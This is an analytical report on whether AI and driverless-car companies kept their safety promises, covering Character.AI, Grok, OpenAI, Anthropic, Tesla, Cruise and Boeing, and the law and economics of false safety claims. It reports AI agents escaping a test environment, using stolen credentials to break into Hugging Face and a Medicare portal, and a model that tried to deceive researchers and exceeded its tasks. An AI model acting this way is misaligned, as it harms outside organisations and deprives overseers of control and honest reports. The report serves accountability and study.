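Two former Google researchers founded Character.AI in 2021. It lets people talk with chatbots that play celebrities, fictional characters or invented companions. One of the founders, Noam Shazeer, said in 2023 that the technology would greatly help people who were lonely or depressed, but he offered no study to support this.

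In October 2024, Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI, alleging that its platform was responsible for the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Other families alleged that chatbots had sent their children sexual content or encouraged self-harm or violence. Character.AI denied Garcia's allegations. It added pop-ups that pointed users to mental health resources, and in December 2024 it announced a separate model for under-18s, which it said would make sensitive or suggestive replies less likely. Karandeep Anand, who became chief executive in 2025, said the company was "doubling down on trust and safety", according to the CNN story *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (Egypt Independent, 2026).

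A few months after he took over, the campaign group ParentsTogether Action had adults chat for 50 hours on accounts registered to children. It counted 669 harmful interactions, or about one every four and a half minutes. The group was looking for harmful content, so a typical teenager would probably have encountered less, but the new model had not made such content rare for someone who sought it out.

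In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations and let them create only stories and videos. It called this the right response to questions from regulators and others about teenagers and chatbots. In January 2026 it agreed to settle five of the cases, including Garcia's, so no court will decide whether the chatbot caused her son's death.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, blaming high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Two days later, a group of state attorneys general filed a notice asking the bankruptcy court for protections in any sale. They alleged that Character.AI had marketed itself as harmless entertainment "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks", as Bot Mutiny's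 *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports. *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026), from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, puts the number of attorneys general at 40 and adds the allegation that chatbots had posed as licensed professionals. In December, Character.AI said that a buyer had won its platform at auction, subject to court approval, and that the transfer would not include minors' accounts and data.

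Character.AI's assurance about its model for teenagers cannot be tested, because the company promised only that bad replies would be less likely and never published how often they had occurred before. Less than a year later, it ended open-ended chat for minors. That decision is the best available evidence that the earlier protections were inadequate, though the company did not say they were.

### Grok's extremist posts

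Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers many users in public on the social network X. Anyone can therefore read its failures and identify them as failures without having to prove their consequences.

When Musk launched Grok 3 in February 2025, he called it a "maximally truth-seeking" AI, and he has argued that this quality matters most for safety. In May, Grok repeatedly brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions and promised tighter review of such changes and a 24-hour monitoring team.

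On 4 July Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Four days later, Grok posted praise of Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and apologised for the "horrific behavior". It said an update to the software around the model, live for 16 hours, had made Grok echo extremist posts by X's users. The new instructions had included a line about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The day after Grok's posts, xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report, which it published in August.

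Musk did not tie his "truth-seeking" claim to any checkable outcome. The May promise is more specific, but it cannot be tested either, because xAI has not shown whether the monitoring team existed in July or who had reviewed the new instructions. If both safeguards were in place, they did not stop a serious fault from running for most of a day.

### Grok's sexualised images

Around the end of 2025, X's users discovered that Grok would edit photographs of real people to undress them or put them in bikinis. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok had produced over 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million were sexualised and that some 23,000 appeared to show children.

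X first held users responsible, warning that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). In mid-January 2026, X announced that it had introduced technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The restriction applied to both paying and non-paying users.

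Nine Reuters reporters then tested Grok with photographs of themselves and one another, often telling it that the person pictured had not consented. It produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 prompts, and 29 of 43 in a second round later that month. Rival chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same or similar requests. Reuters also found that Grok's public account on X was producing fewer such images than before, but the reporters had got theirs from the chatbot itself. xAI did not answer their detailed questions and sent its standard reply, "Legacy Media Lies".

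In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated content still on the platform. The verdict on the January assurance is "mixed" because its wording covered the Grok account, where the surge of such content did subside. But most people would have taken it to mean that Grok had stopped undressing strangers, which it had not.

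Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation into X in January. By October it had found that some users who had not verified their age could still reach pornography on X, and the company had changed its systems to block this, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Ofcom also disclosed new restrictions on Grok. It has not yet decided whether X met its legal duty to protect people in Britain from illegal content, the part of the case that covers the images.

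## Have AI companies done the safety work they promised before release?

AI developers promise to test their models before release, publish the results and, in some cases, hold back a model that looks too dangerous. Outsiders can check whether a company kept these promises without determining whether a chatbot harmed anyone, but they often see only the evidence the company chooses to publish.

### The White House commitments

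Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, and nine more companies had signed a year later. They promised to attack their own models in search of dangerous behaviour, which the industry calls red-teaming, and to let outside experts do the same. They also promised to protect their models' weights, the numbers someone would need to copy to run a model themselves, and to publish each model's abilities, limitations and safety test results. The White House created no way to check whether the companies complied.

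In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on the eight commitments, using only documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, and two researchers independently answered each question for every company. A company got the point only if a document showed that it had done what it promised. The two researchers agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

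The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. Apple, the last to sign, scored 13.3%. The items closest to safety work before a release had some of the weaker results:

| What the company's own documents showed | Companies, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| It reported its model's capabilities | 16 |
| It had outsiders red-team the model | 8 |
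| It red-teamed the model internally | 7 |
| It reported safety evaluations | 5 |
| Its red-teaming covered every risk area in the commitments | 2 |

Every company published what its model could do, which also helps to sell it, but fewer than a third published safety evaluations.

Protection of model weights scored worst. The study's abstract gives an average of 17%, with 11 companies at zero, while its results section gives 22.9%. The averages differ because Palantir, a data-analysis company, appears among the zeros in the introduction but has all three points in the detailed table. Low scores don't show that the weights were badly protected, since companies have good reason not to describe their defences in public and some of the signatories hardly develop models at all.

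A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate document. The company may have done the work without publishing it, since only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. Other scores are probably too high. The average for watermarking AI-generated images and audio was 92%, partly because companies that make neither got the points automatically. The yes-or-no scoring also doesn't measure how thorough the work was, so a hurried week of red-teaming earns the same point as three careful months.

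OpenAI and Anthropic kept their commitment to red-team their models, at least in the basic sense that people inside and outside each company tested the models for the named risks. For most of the other signatories, there is no way to check whether they kept the same commitment.

### Late and missing safety reports

The companies also told the White House that they would publish a report for every significant new model the commitments covered. In 2025, several reports appeared weeks after the public had started using the models, and one never appeared.

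Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and published a safety report on 16 April. Between those dates, Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product, told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental", that Google had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the report when the model became generally available. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking safety promises it had made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments.

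OpenAI released its "deep research" tool on 2 February 2025 and published the safety report 23 days later, as it extended the tool to more subscribers. When it released GPT-4.1 that April, it published no separate report. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". The July 2023 version of the commitments partly supports this explanation, because it covers only models more powerful overall than the industry's best at the time. But that wording leaves OpenAI to decide which of its models need a report.

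xAI never signed the White House commitments, but it did join the ones made in Seoul. In February 2025 it published a draft safety framework and promised a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline by about another three months. Its report on Grok 4, as the previous section noted, also came out only in August, about six weeks after the launch. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI and directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit organisation, had written in July that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but the public had no results to look at.

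xAI's promise of a revised framework within three months failed. Google's promise to publish held up for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only narrowly, because the White House text sets no deadline. Whether OpenAI owed a report on GPT-4.1 cannot be tested without an agreed definition of a significant model. The delays matter because a report published after a launch doesn't prove that the tests came before it, as the late outside testing of GPT-4o showed.

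### What OpenAI's directors heard about GPT-4

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve releases of their most powerful models. According to a 2025 Wall Street Journal article adapted from a book by its reporter Keach Hagey, Sam Altman told OpenAI's directors in late 2022 that the board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found that the board had approved only one. In 2024, Toner said that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes on several occasions.

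OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, answered Toner by citing a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which concluded that the directors who briefly removed Altman in November 2023 did not do so out of concern about product safety. That conclusion is about the directors' motives and does not establish what Altman told them about the approvals. OpenAI released only a summary of the review.

A related episode is better documented because Microsoft eventually confirmed it. In 2022 Microsoft tested a version of Bing in India that some OpenAI employees believed contained GPT-4, which had not yet been released. Microsoft first told the New York Times that the test did not use an OpenAI model. It later acknowledged that some results came from an early version of GPT-4 and that the joint safety board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

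Altman's alleged statement was private, so it is not a safety assurance and this report gives no verdict on it. It still affects how far to trust a company's public statement that an internal board reviews its launches. If the reports are right, a director could find out whether a review had happened only by asking for the paperwork, which members of the public can't do.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

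The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an independent analysis, says the central promise was to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The original text said this "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in such a case, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

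The policy affected at least one launch. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against theft and against misuse for weapons, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the level that required them. Eight days earlier, however, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard for that level, so the version it met at launch no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders.

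On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Shapero's (2026) *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* reports its explanation that the industry had not reached the consensus on risks the company had hoped for. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

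Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the pause with a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside review of those reports. It also has an appendix on commitments that depend on competitors. TIME reported that Anthropic still promised to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Anthropic's argument is coherent, since a pause by one company does nothing about models built elsewhere. But it had competitors in 2023 too, and a promise to pause is worth little unless it still applies when pausing hurts the company. The commentator thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now treat all such promises by AI companies as worthless.

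The criticism sharpened on 18 November 2026, when the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to the news site The Next Web, and its organisers also cited the February decision. The center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Hendrycks's work for xAI, a competitor, is a reason for some caution about the organiser, though not about the signatories. Anthropic had argued in August that its commitment to scaling AI safely had not changed and that its safeguards prevented misbehaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

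Anthropic's original promise not to train or release a model without the safeguards required by its 2023 policy cannot be tested, because the company itself judged whether its safeguards were sufficient. The promise lasted less than two and a half years, so it would have been a mistake to rely on it as a lasting constraint. Anthropic lists three further versions of the replacement policy between April and May 2026, so a fair check on any launch has to start with the version in force that day.

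A company may keep a promise that requires little of it, so *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed what the policies of 12 companies commit them to do. It used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in other dangerous industries.

### OpenAI's agents

An AI agent carries out tasks by itself, for instance by browsing websites or running code. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it said in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had "prioritized safety as an inherent part of the system" and had given the tool for running code only limited internet access. The claim about priorities cannot be tested because it doesn't specify an outcome.

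The most serious known incidents involved agents that OpenAI was still training or testing. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of them had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that they were looking for information they needed for a task. The break-in shows that testing before release can itself endanger outsiders. Amazon's prototype drones crashed on a remote range, but OpenAI's test environment had a route to other people's computers. The break-in does not contradict the 2025 launch statement, because these agents did not have the same controls as the public product.

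OpenAI had monitored some of its internal work, mainly the activities it considered riskiest, but it acknowledges in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that this monitoring did not cover every run in which a model could use tools. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had also seen "early signs of agents using the internet in unintended ways" before the break-in and had published some of them, including in its safety report on GPT-5.6. OpenAI therefore had a warning of this type of behaviour before its agents reached Hugging Face.

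An earlier breach took much longer to become known. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed.

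OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened, following a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI took at least another 29 days to tell Australia, and did so on 10 September by emailing an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff noticed the email about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI had sent it. OpenAI therefore caused most of the delay, though the Australian government added a small part.

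In its email, OpenAI said the agent had read parts of program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. The company said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records or personal information. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

Wang and colleagues had given OpenAI full marks for sharing safety information, partly because it had a formal agreement with a US government institute. The score reflected the channels OpenAI had for sharing information at the end of 2024. As the Medicare case shows, it did not measure how quickly the company would tell a government whose systems its agent had entered.

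### The pauses and the shelved model

OpenAI's promises are also conditional. Its *Preparedness Framework* says the company will not deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. For a model that reaches the next threshold, "Critical", OpenAI also promises safeguards during development. An internal group recommends which safeguards to require, but OpenAI's leaders can reject its advice. The framework lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable protection, and OpenAI had this kind of exception before Anthropic did.

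OpenAI acted on these promises in the summer of 2026. On 7 August it determined that Astra, a model it was developing, might have Critical ability in cyberattacks. It extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools and kept a significant number of Astra training and test runs on hold until they met stricter security rules. On 18 August it disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

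On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical threshold, and the company released the model later that month. It added safeguards before launch, as it had promised to do if a model reached that threshold. Whether those safeguards "sufficiently" minimised the risk cannot be tested, because OpenAI set the standard and judged the result. Any promise that depends on a test result also leaves a gap, because a model has a dangerous ability before a test reveals it, and OpenAI trained Astra under lighter rules until August.

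The clearest case of restraint came on 28 September, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra.

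OpenAI had some self-interested reasons to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. An agent that ignores its instructions is a poor product, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, when the company's recent incidents were bound to come up. Still, OpenAI gave up a launch that was only weeks away, and kept its promise not to release a model until it met the company's safety standard. When OpenAI defended its one-week test of GPT-4o, outsiders had only its word that a bad result would have changed the launch, but with GPT-6.1 Astra a bad result did change it. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

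OpenAI had also stopped training its most advanced models on 20 September, and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It resumed on 1 October. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, its most advanced training now has no live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI did add safeguards, but its condition for resuming was its own confidence, which outsiders cannot test.

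During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such training run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so nobody can yet hold OpenAI to this as a promise. OpenAI has since argued that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Anthropic gave much the same reason for dropping its pledge. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are therefore limited evidence of what it would do if a rival were about to overtake it.

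### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Outside evaluation is one of the few ways to check a developer's account of its own safety work. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In late August, METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis alongside OpenAI's 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

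In early October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. In an open letter on 8 October, the three denied mishandling sensitive information, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They wrote that the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

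Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving people's ability to monitor AI models. The letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called the researchers' conduct a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Chan noted that it did not give more specific reasons.

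Both accounts could be partly true. A company that works on dangerous capabilities needs to control what information leaves the company, and an employee can break its rules in good faith while helping an evaluator. Without seeing the messages, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI enforced its policy fairly. The researchers also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors into the company. That promise can't be tested yet, but one useful sign will be whether METR or a similar group publishes another analysis as detailed as the one in August, and whether it reports difficulty talking to staff.

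### Worse safety or better reporting?

By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune. The number of published cases depends on how many incidents happen, what share the company detects and what share of those it discloses, so a developer with more incidents can publish fewer cases. For example, a developer that had 100 incidents, detected 10% of them and published half of those would report five, while one that had 40 incidents, detected half and published all of those would report 20.

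The dates suggest that much of the increase at OpenAI came from better detection and disclosure. Most of the 19 cases happened in May or June, before the company widened its monitoring, and it found the Medicare breach only by reviewing old runs. The burst of publications in the autumn therefore doesn't mean that its agents were behaving worse then. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed tests in which their models reached real organisations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

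But better reporting doesn't make the incidents less serious. In May and June OpenAI's safeguards failed to keep agents out of other organisations' systems, and the company didn't notice the Medicare breach for weeks. The 19 cases are probably an undercount. OpenAI commented publicly on one incident, involving a wiki, only after a news report exposed it. The company said it had considered the incident similar to ones it had already shared, and that it was still notifying people its models had affected in less significant ways.

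No one can calculate a useful rate from the 19 cases either. Dividing them by the billions of runs that OpenAI reviewed would be misleading, because many of those runs may have had no way of reaching an outside system. A useful rate would count only runs that could reach one, and it would need a fixed definition of an incident. OpenAI says the field has no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends what incident reports should contain and what information developers should keep for investigators.

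The delay between an incident and its discovery would be easier to track than a rate. OpenAI now aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting something worrying, but it took up to 54 days to document the Medicare breach. If the company publishes the dates of every future incident and its discovery, outsiders will be able to see whether detection has improved. The 30-minute target can't show that by itself, because it doesn't cover incidents that the monitoring misses.

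## What does a false safety assurance cost the company or the executive who gives it?

If false safety assurances carry no penalty, companies will announce that their products are safe whether or not they have tested them carefully, and the public will learn nothing from the announcements. The penalty for false assurances therefore affects how much the public can learn from a true one.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

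Economists call a statement "cheap talk" when the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener can't verify it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982) worked out how much a listener can learn from cheap talk when the speaker wants to exaggerate slightly. Suppose safety runs from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely, and a company wants the public to think its product is 0.1 safer than it is. Nobody would believe an exact figure, because the company would inflate it. But the company could still credibly call its product "poor" if its safety is below 0.3 and "good" if it is above.

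The public would estimate the product's safety at 0.15 if the company said "poor" and at 0.65 if it said "good". A company whose product's safety is exactly 0.3 wants the public to believe 0.4, which is equally far from both estimates. Companies below 0.3 do better by saying "poor" and companies above it by saying "good", so neither group has a reason to lie. The dividing line falls as companies want to exaggerate more. When the desired exaggeration reaches 0.25, the line is at zero and every company says "good", so the word no longer helps the public tell safe products from unsafe ones. A company about to launch usually wants the public to think its product very safe whatever the truth, so its assurance provides little information without supporting evidence.

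In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Michael Spence explained that employers who can't see how able an applicant is can still learn something from a degree if less able people find it harder to earn. A penalty for false statements can make a safety assurance informative in the same way, because an unsafe company is more likely to face the penalty.

Suppose that saying "our cars are safe" brings a company $100 million, whether or not it is true. The chance that a court later penalises the statement is 1% if the cars are safe and 30% if they are unsafe. A $1 million fine would then cost a safe company $10,000 on average and an unsafe one $300,000, so both would make the statement. A fine between about $333 million and $10 billion would make the statement informative, because only the safe company would still gain by making it. If courts caught only 3% of unsafe companies, the lower limit would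 rise to $3.3 billion.

### When silence is informative

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that a company's silence can be revealing if it could have proved its claim. Suppose five robotaxi fleets have one, two, three, four and five injury crashes per million miles, and each can prove its rate for free. If all five are silent, the public assumes each has the average rate of three, so the two best fleets gain by publishing. That raises the average among the silent fleets to four, so the fleet with three publishes too, and then the fleet with four does the same. Only the worst fleet gains nothing by publishing, so the public can infer its rate from its silence.

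This reasoning fails if proof is expensive, if the public doesn't know whether the company has the figures, or if few people notice the silence. All three problems affect driverless cars. Most operators don't publish their mileage, some may have driven too little for a meaningful crash rate, and passengers are unlikely to know which operators publish. The argument is even weaker for chatbots, because developers haven't agreed on a common measure to disclose.

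### Why Tesla's investors lost

In the United States, investors bring many of the lawsuits over false corporate statements. Under the main antifraud rule, they must show that a statement about an important fact was false or misleading, that the speaker knew this or was reckless about it, and that the investors lost money as a result. Riders and pedestrians can't use this rule unless they also bought the company's shares.

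Two doctrines protect many safety assurances. Courts treat vague praise as "puffery", on the theory that no reasonable investor relies on it. A 1995 law also protects forecasts if the company attaches meaningful warnings. Davis Polk's *Ninth Circuit affirms dismissal of securities class action against Tesla* (2021) describes an earlier case in which the law protected Tesla's goal of building 5,000 cars a week, even though the investors pointed to factory staff who had told Musk it was unreasonable.

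Investors sued Tesla over what the company and Musk had said about self-driving between 2019 and 2023. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín dismissed the suit in September 2024. She found most of the statements to be protected forecasts, too general to support a claim, or not false when made, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla, Musk Get Investor Lawsuit Over Self-Driving Tech Tossed* (2024). The investors argued that "absurdly safe" and "superhuman" meant safer than a human driver. The judge ruled that such phrases "are not objectively verifiable", as quoted in Electrek's *Elon Musk celebrates winning lawsuit over Tesla self-driving claims with embarrassing defense*. An executive thus runs less legal risk by calling a car "absurdly safe" than by giving a number that someone could check.

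The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals upheld the dismissal in December 2025 without relying on puffery (*Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc*, 2025). It read Musk's statements as claiming only that a driver with the technology was safer than a driver without it, because Tesla also told customers to stay fully attentive. The judges added that later events could not show that a statement was false when Musk made it, and that Tesla's repeated warnings about delays weakened any inference of fraud. Mealey's *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology* (2026) reports that the court refused to rehear the case in January 2026.

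An executive may therefore build a long record of sincere but wrong forecasts without ever committing securities fraud. The 2016 promise about Tesla's hardware failed, but Musk's admission ten years later does not prove that he knew it was false at the time.

A newer suit in Texas covers purchases of Tesla shares from April 2023 to June 2025 and names Musk and two finance chiefs, according to CFO Dive. In April 2026, Tesla asked the judge to dismiss the suit, arguing that the company had already defeated "nearly identical allegations" (Law360, *Morand v. Tesla, Inc. et al*).

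### Which claims survived against Cruise

GM's investors did somewhat better in March 2025, when Judge Shalina Kumar of the federal court in Michigan ruled on which of their claims could go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes the investors' factual allegations are true, so her rulings aren't findings that anyone lied. FindLaw's *In re: General Motors Company Securities Litigation* reproduces the opinion.

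| Statement | Ruling |
|---|---|
| Cruise's cars were "safer than a human driver" | Dismissed, because the complaint had no figures for human drivers |
| The cars were "fully driverless" | Dismissed, because investors would have understood this to mean only that nobody sat at the wheel |
| The cars ran with "the human out of the loop" | Plausibly false, but dismissed because the complaint didn't show that the speaker, former chief executive Dan Ammann, knew this |
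| The cars had "Level 4" autonomy | Allowed against Cruise, Kyle Vogt and Gil West, but dismissed against GM, its executives and Ammann |
| The car stopped after hitting the pedestrian in October 2023 | Allowed against Cruise and Vogt |

The first ruling matters most for safety assurances. The investors alleged that, at Cruise's crash rate, the driving public would hit children more than 27 times a day. Judge Kumar answered that they hadn't said how often human drivers do so. Her point is statistically sound, but the investors then need a benchmark that even specialists dispute. A company can therefore make a comparative claim without publishing the data behind it, and defeat a lawsuit because the plaintiffs lack the data to challenge it.

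Calling its cars "Level 4" was riskier for Cruise because an engineering standard defines the term. A Level 4 car must do all the driving within its set limits and bring itself to a safe stop when something goes wrong. The investors alleged that remote staff directed the cars 2% to 4% of the time and that cars often stalled in traffic. If so, the label was wrong, and showing that doesn't require a human crash rate for comparison.

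Vogt and West remained in the case largely because they allegedly received briefings on the most serious safety risks and monthly reports on remote assistance. Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, attended board meetings and heard about Cruise's progress, but the judge saw no sign that she knew the details that would have made the "Level 4" description false.

In February 2026 Judge Kumar dismissed the last claims against GM and its officers, according to *GM Wins Motion for Reconsideration, Securing Full Dismissal of Securities Class Action* (2026), an announcement by GM's lawyers at Paul, Weiss. The investors asked her in June to let the rest of the case proceed as a class action, according to Law360's *Shamoon, et al v. General Motors Company et al* (2023).

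Cruise paid $2 million in two federal fines, less than six minutes of GM's revenue, but it lost far more in other ways. The California DMV suspended its driverless cars from the state's roads, partly because of what Cruise had failed to disclose. GM's shares also fell by about 2%, 5% and 3% after three disclosures that autumn, according to the investors. Those declines reflect the crash, the recall and the suspension as well as any false statement, so they can't be attributed to the assurances alone.

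### The Boeing orders

Regulators rarely penalise chief executives for assurances about safety. But in September 2022 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, penalised both Boeing and its former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, over statements about the safety of the 737 MAX airliner. Boeing agreed to pay $200 million and Muilenburg $1 million. The 737 MAX had crashed twice, killing 346 people. The crashes involved MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down.

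In 2018, a month after the first crash, Boeing called the MAX "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies" in a press release that Muilenburg had edited and approved. SEC (2022) found that an internal review had already identified MCAS as an ongoing "airplane safety issue" and that Boeing had begun to redesign it. Six weeks after the second crash, Muilenburg said that no "surprise or gap" had slipped through certification, although he knew of information that called this into question.

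The first statement sounds like puffery, but it became costly because Boeing's own documents contradicted it. The SEC also had less to prove than Tesla's investors, because it charged negligence, which doesn't require an intent to deceive. NYU Law's *Defendant Name*, an entry in a database of SEC cases, quotes the order as citing Boeing's "failure to exercise reasonable care". Private investors generally can't sue under the provisions the SEC used.

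Boeing's penalty was 0.3% of its 2022 revenue of about $66.6 billion. Muilenburg had left the company with shares and pension benefits worth about $62 million. Neither he nor Boeing admitted or denied the findings.

The orders are an imperfect guide to assurances made before a launch, because Boeing made both statements after the MAX had entered service, when it already had at least one crash and an internal review to learn from. Before a launch, a company has less evidence that could contradict its assurance, so negligence is harder to prove.

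### What customers can claim

Buyers can sue under consumer-protection law, where puffery is again a defence. In a case over child car seats, a court ruled that phrases such as "advanced safety features" were too vague to be false advertising. The law blog post *“higher standard of safety” is puffery even as to child car seats* (2026) adds that judges have disagreed about whether Uber's old claim to offer "the safest rides on the road" was mere boasting or a checkable claim to be safer than the alternatives. In another car-seat case, the judge held that the maker's descriptions of its rigorous testing and compliance with safety standards were plausibly more than puffery, according to *safety claims aren’t vague in context of child car seats* (2026).

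Tesla faces a suit of this kind over its 2016 hardware promise. In August 2025 a court let part of it proceed as a class action (*class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case*, 2025). The lead plaintiff says he paid an extra $8,000 because he believed the promise. If 25,000 buyers each recovered that much, Tesla would owe $200 million, the same amount as Boeing. The California DMV's case over Tesla's marketing ended without a suspension once the company changed its wording.

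Some states are using consumer law against AI developers. Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier's suit against OpenAI relies on the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, which can apply to claims about ordinary chatbot use, not only to catastrophes.

### California's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes further than general fraud law for the largest AI models. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from these models or how it manages that risk. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million also may not mislead anyone about whether it follows its own published safety framework.

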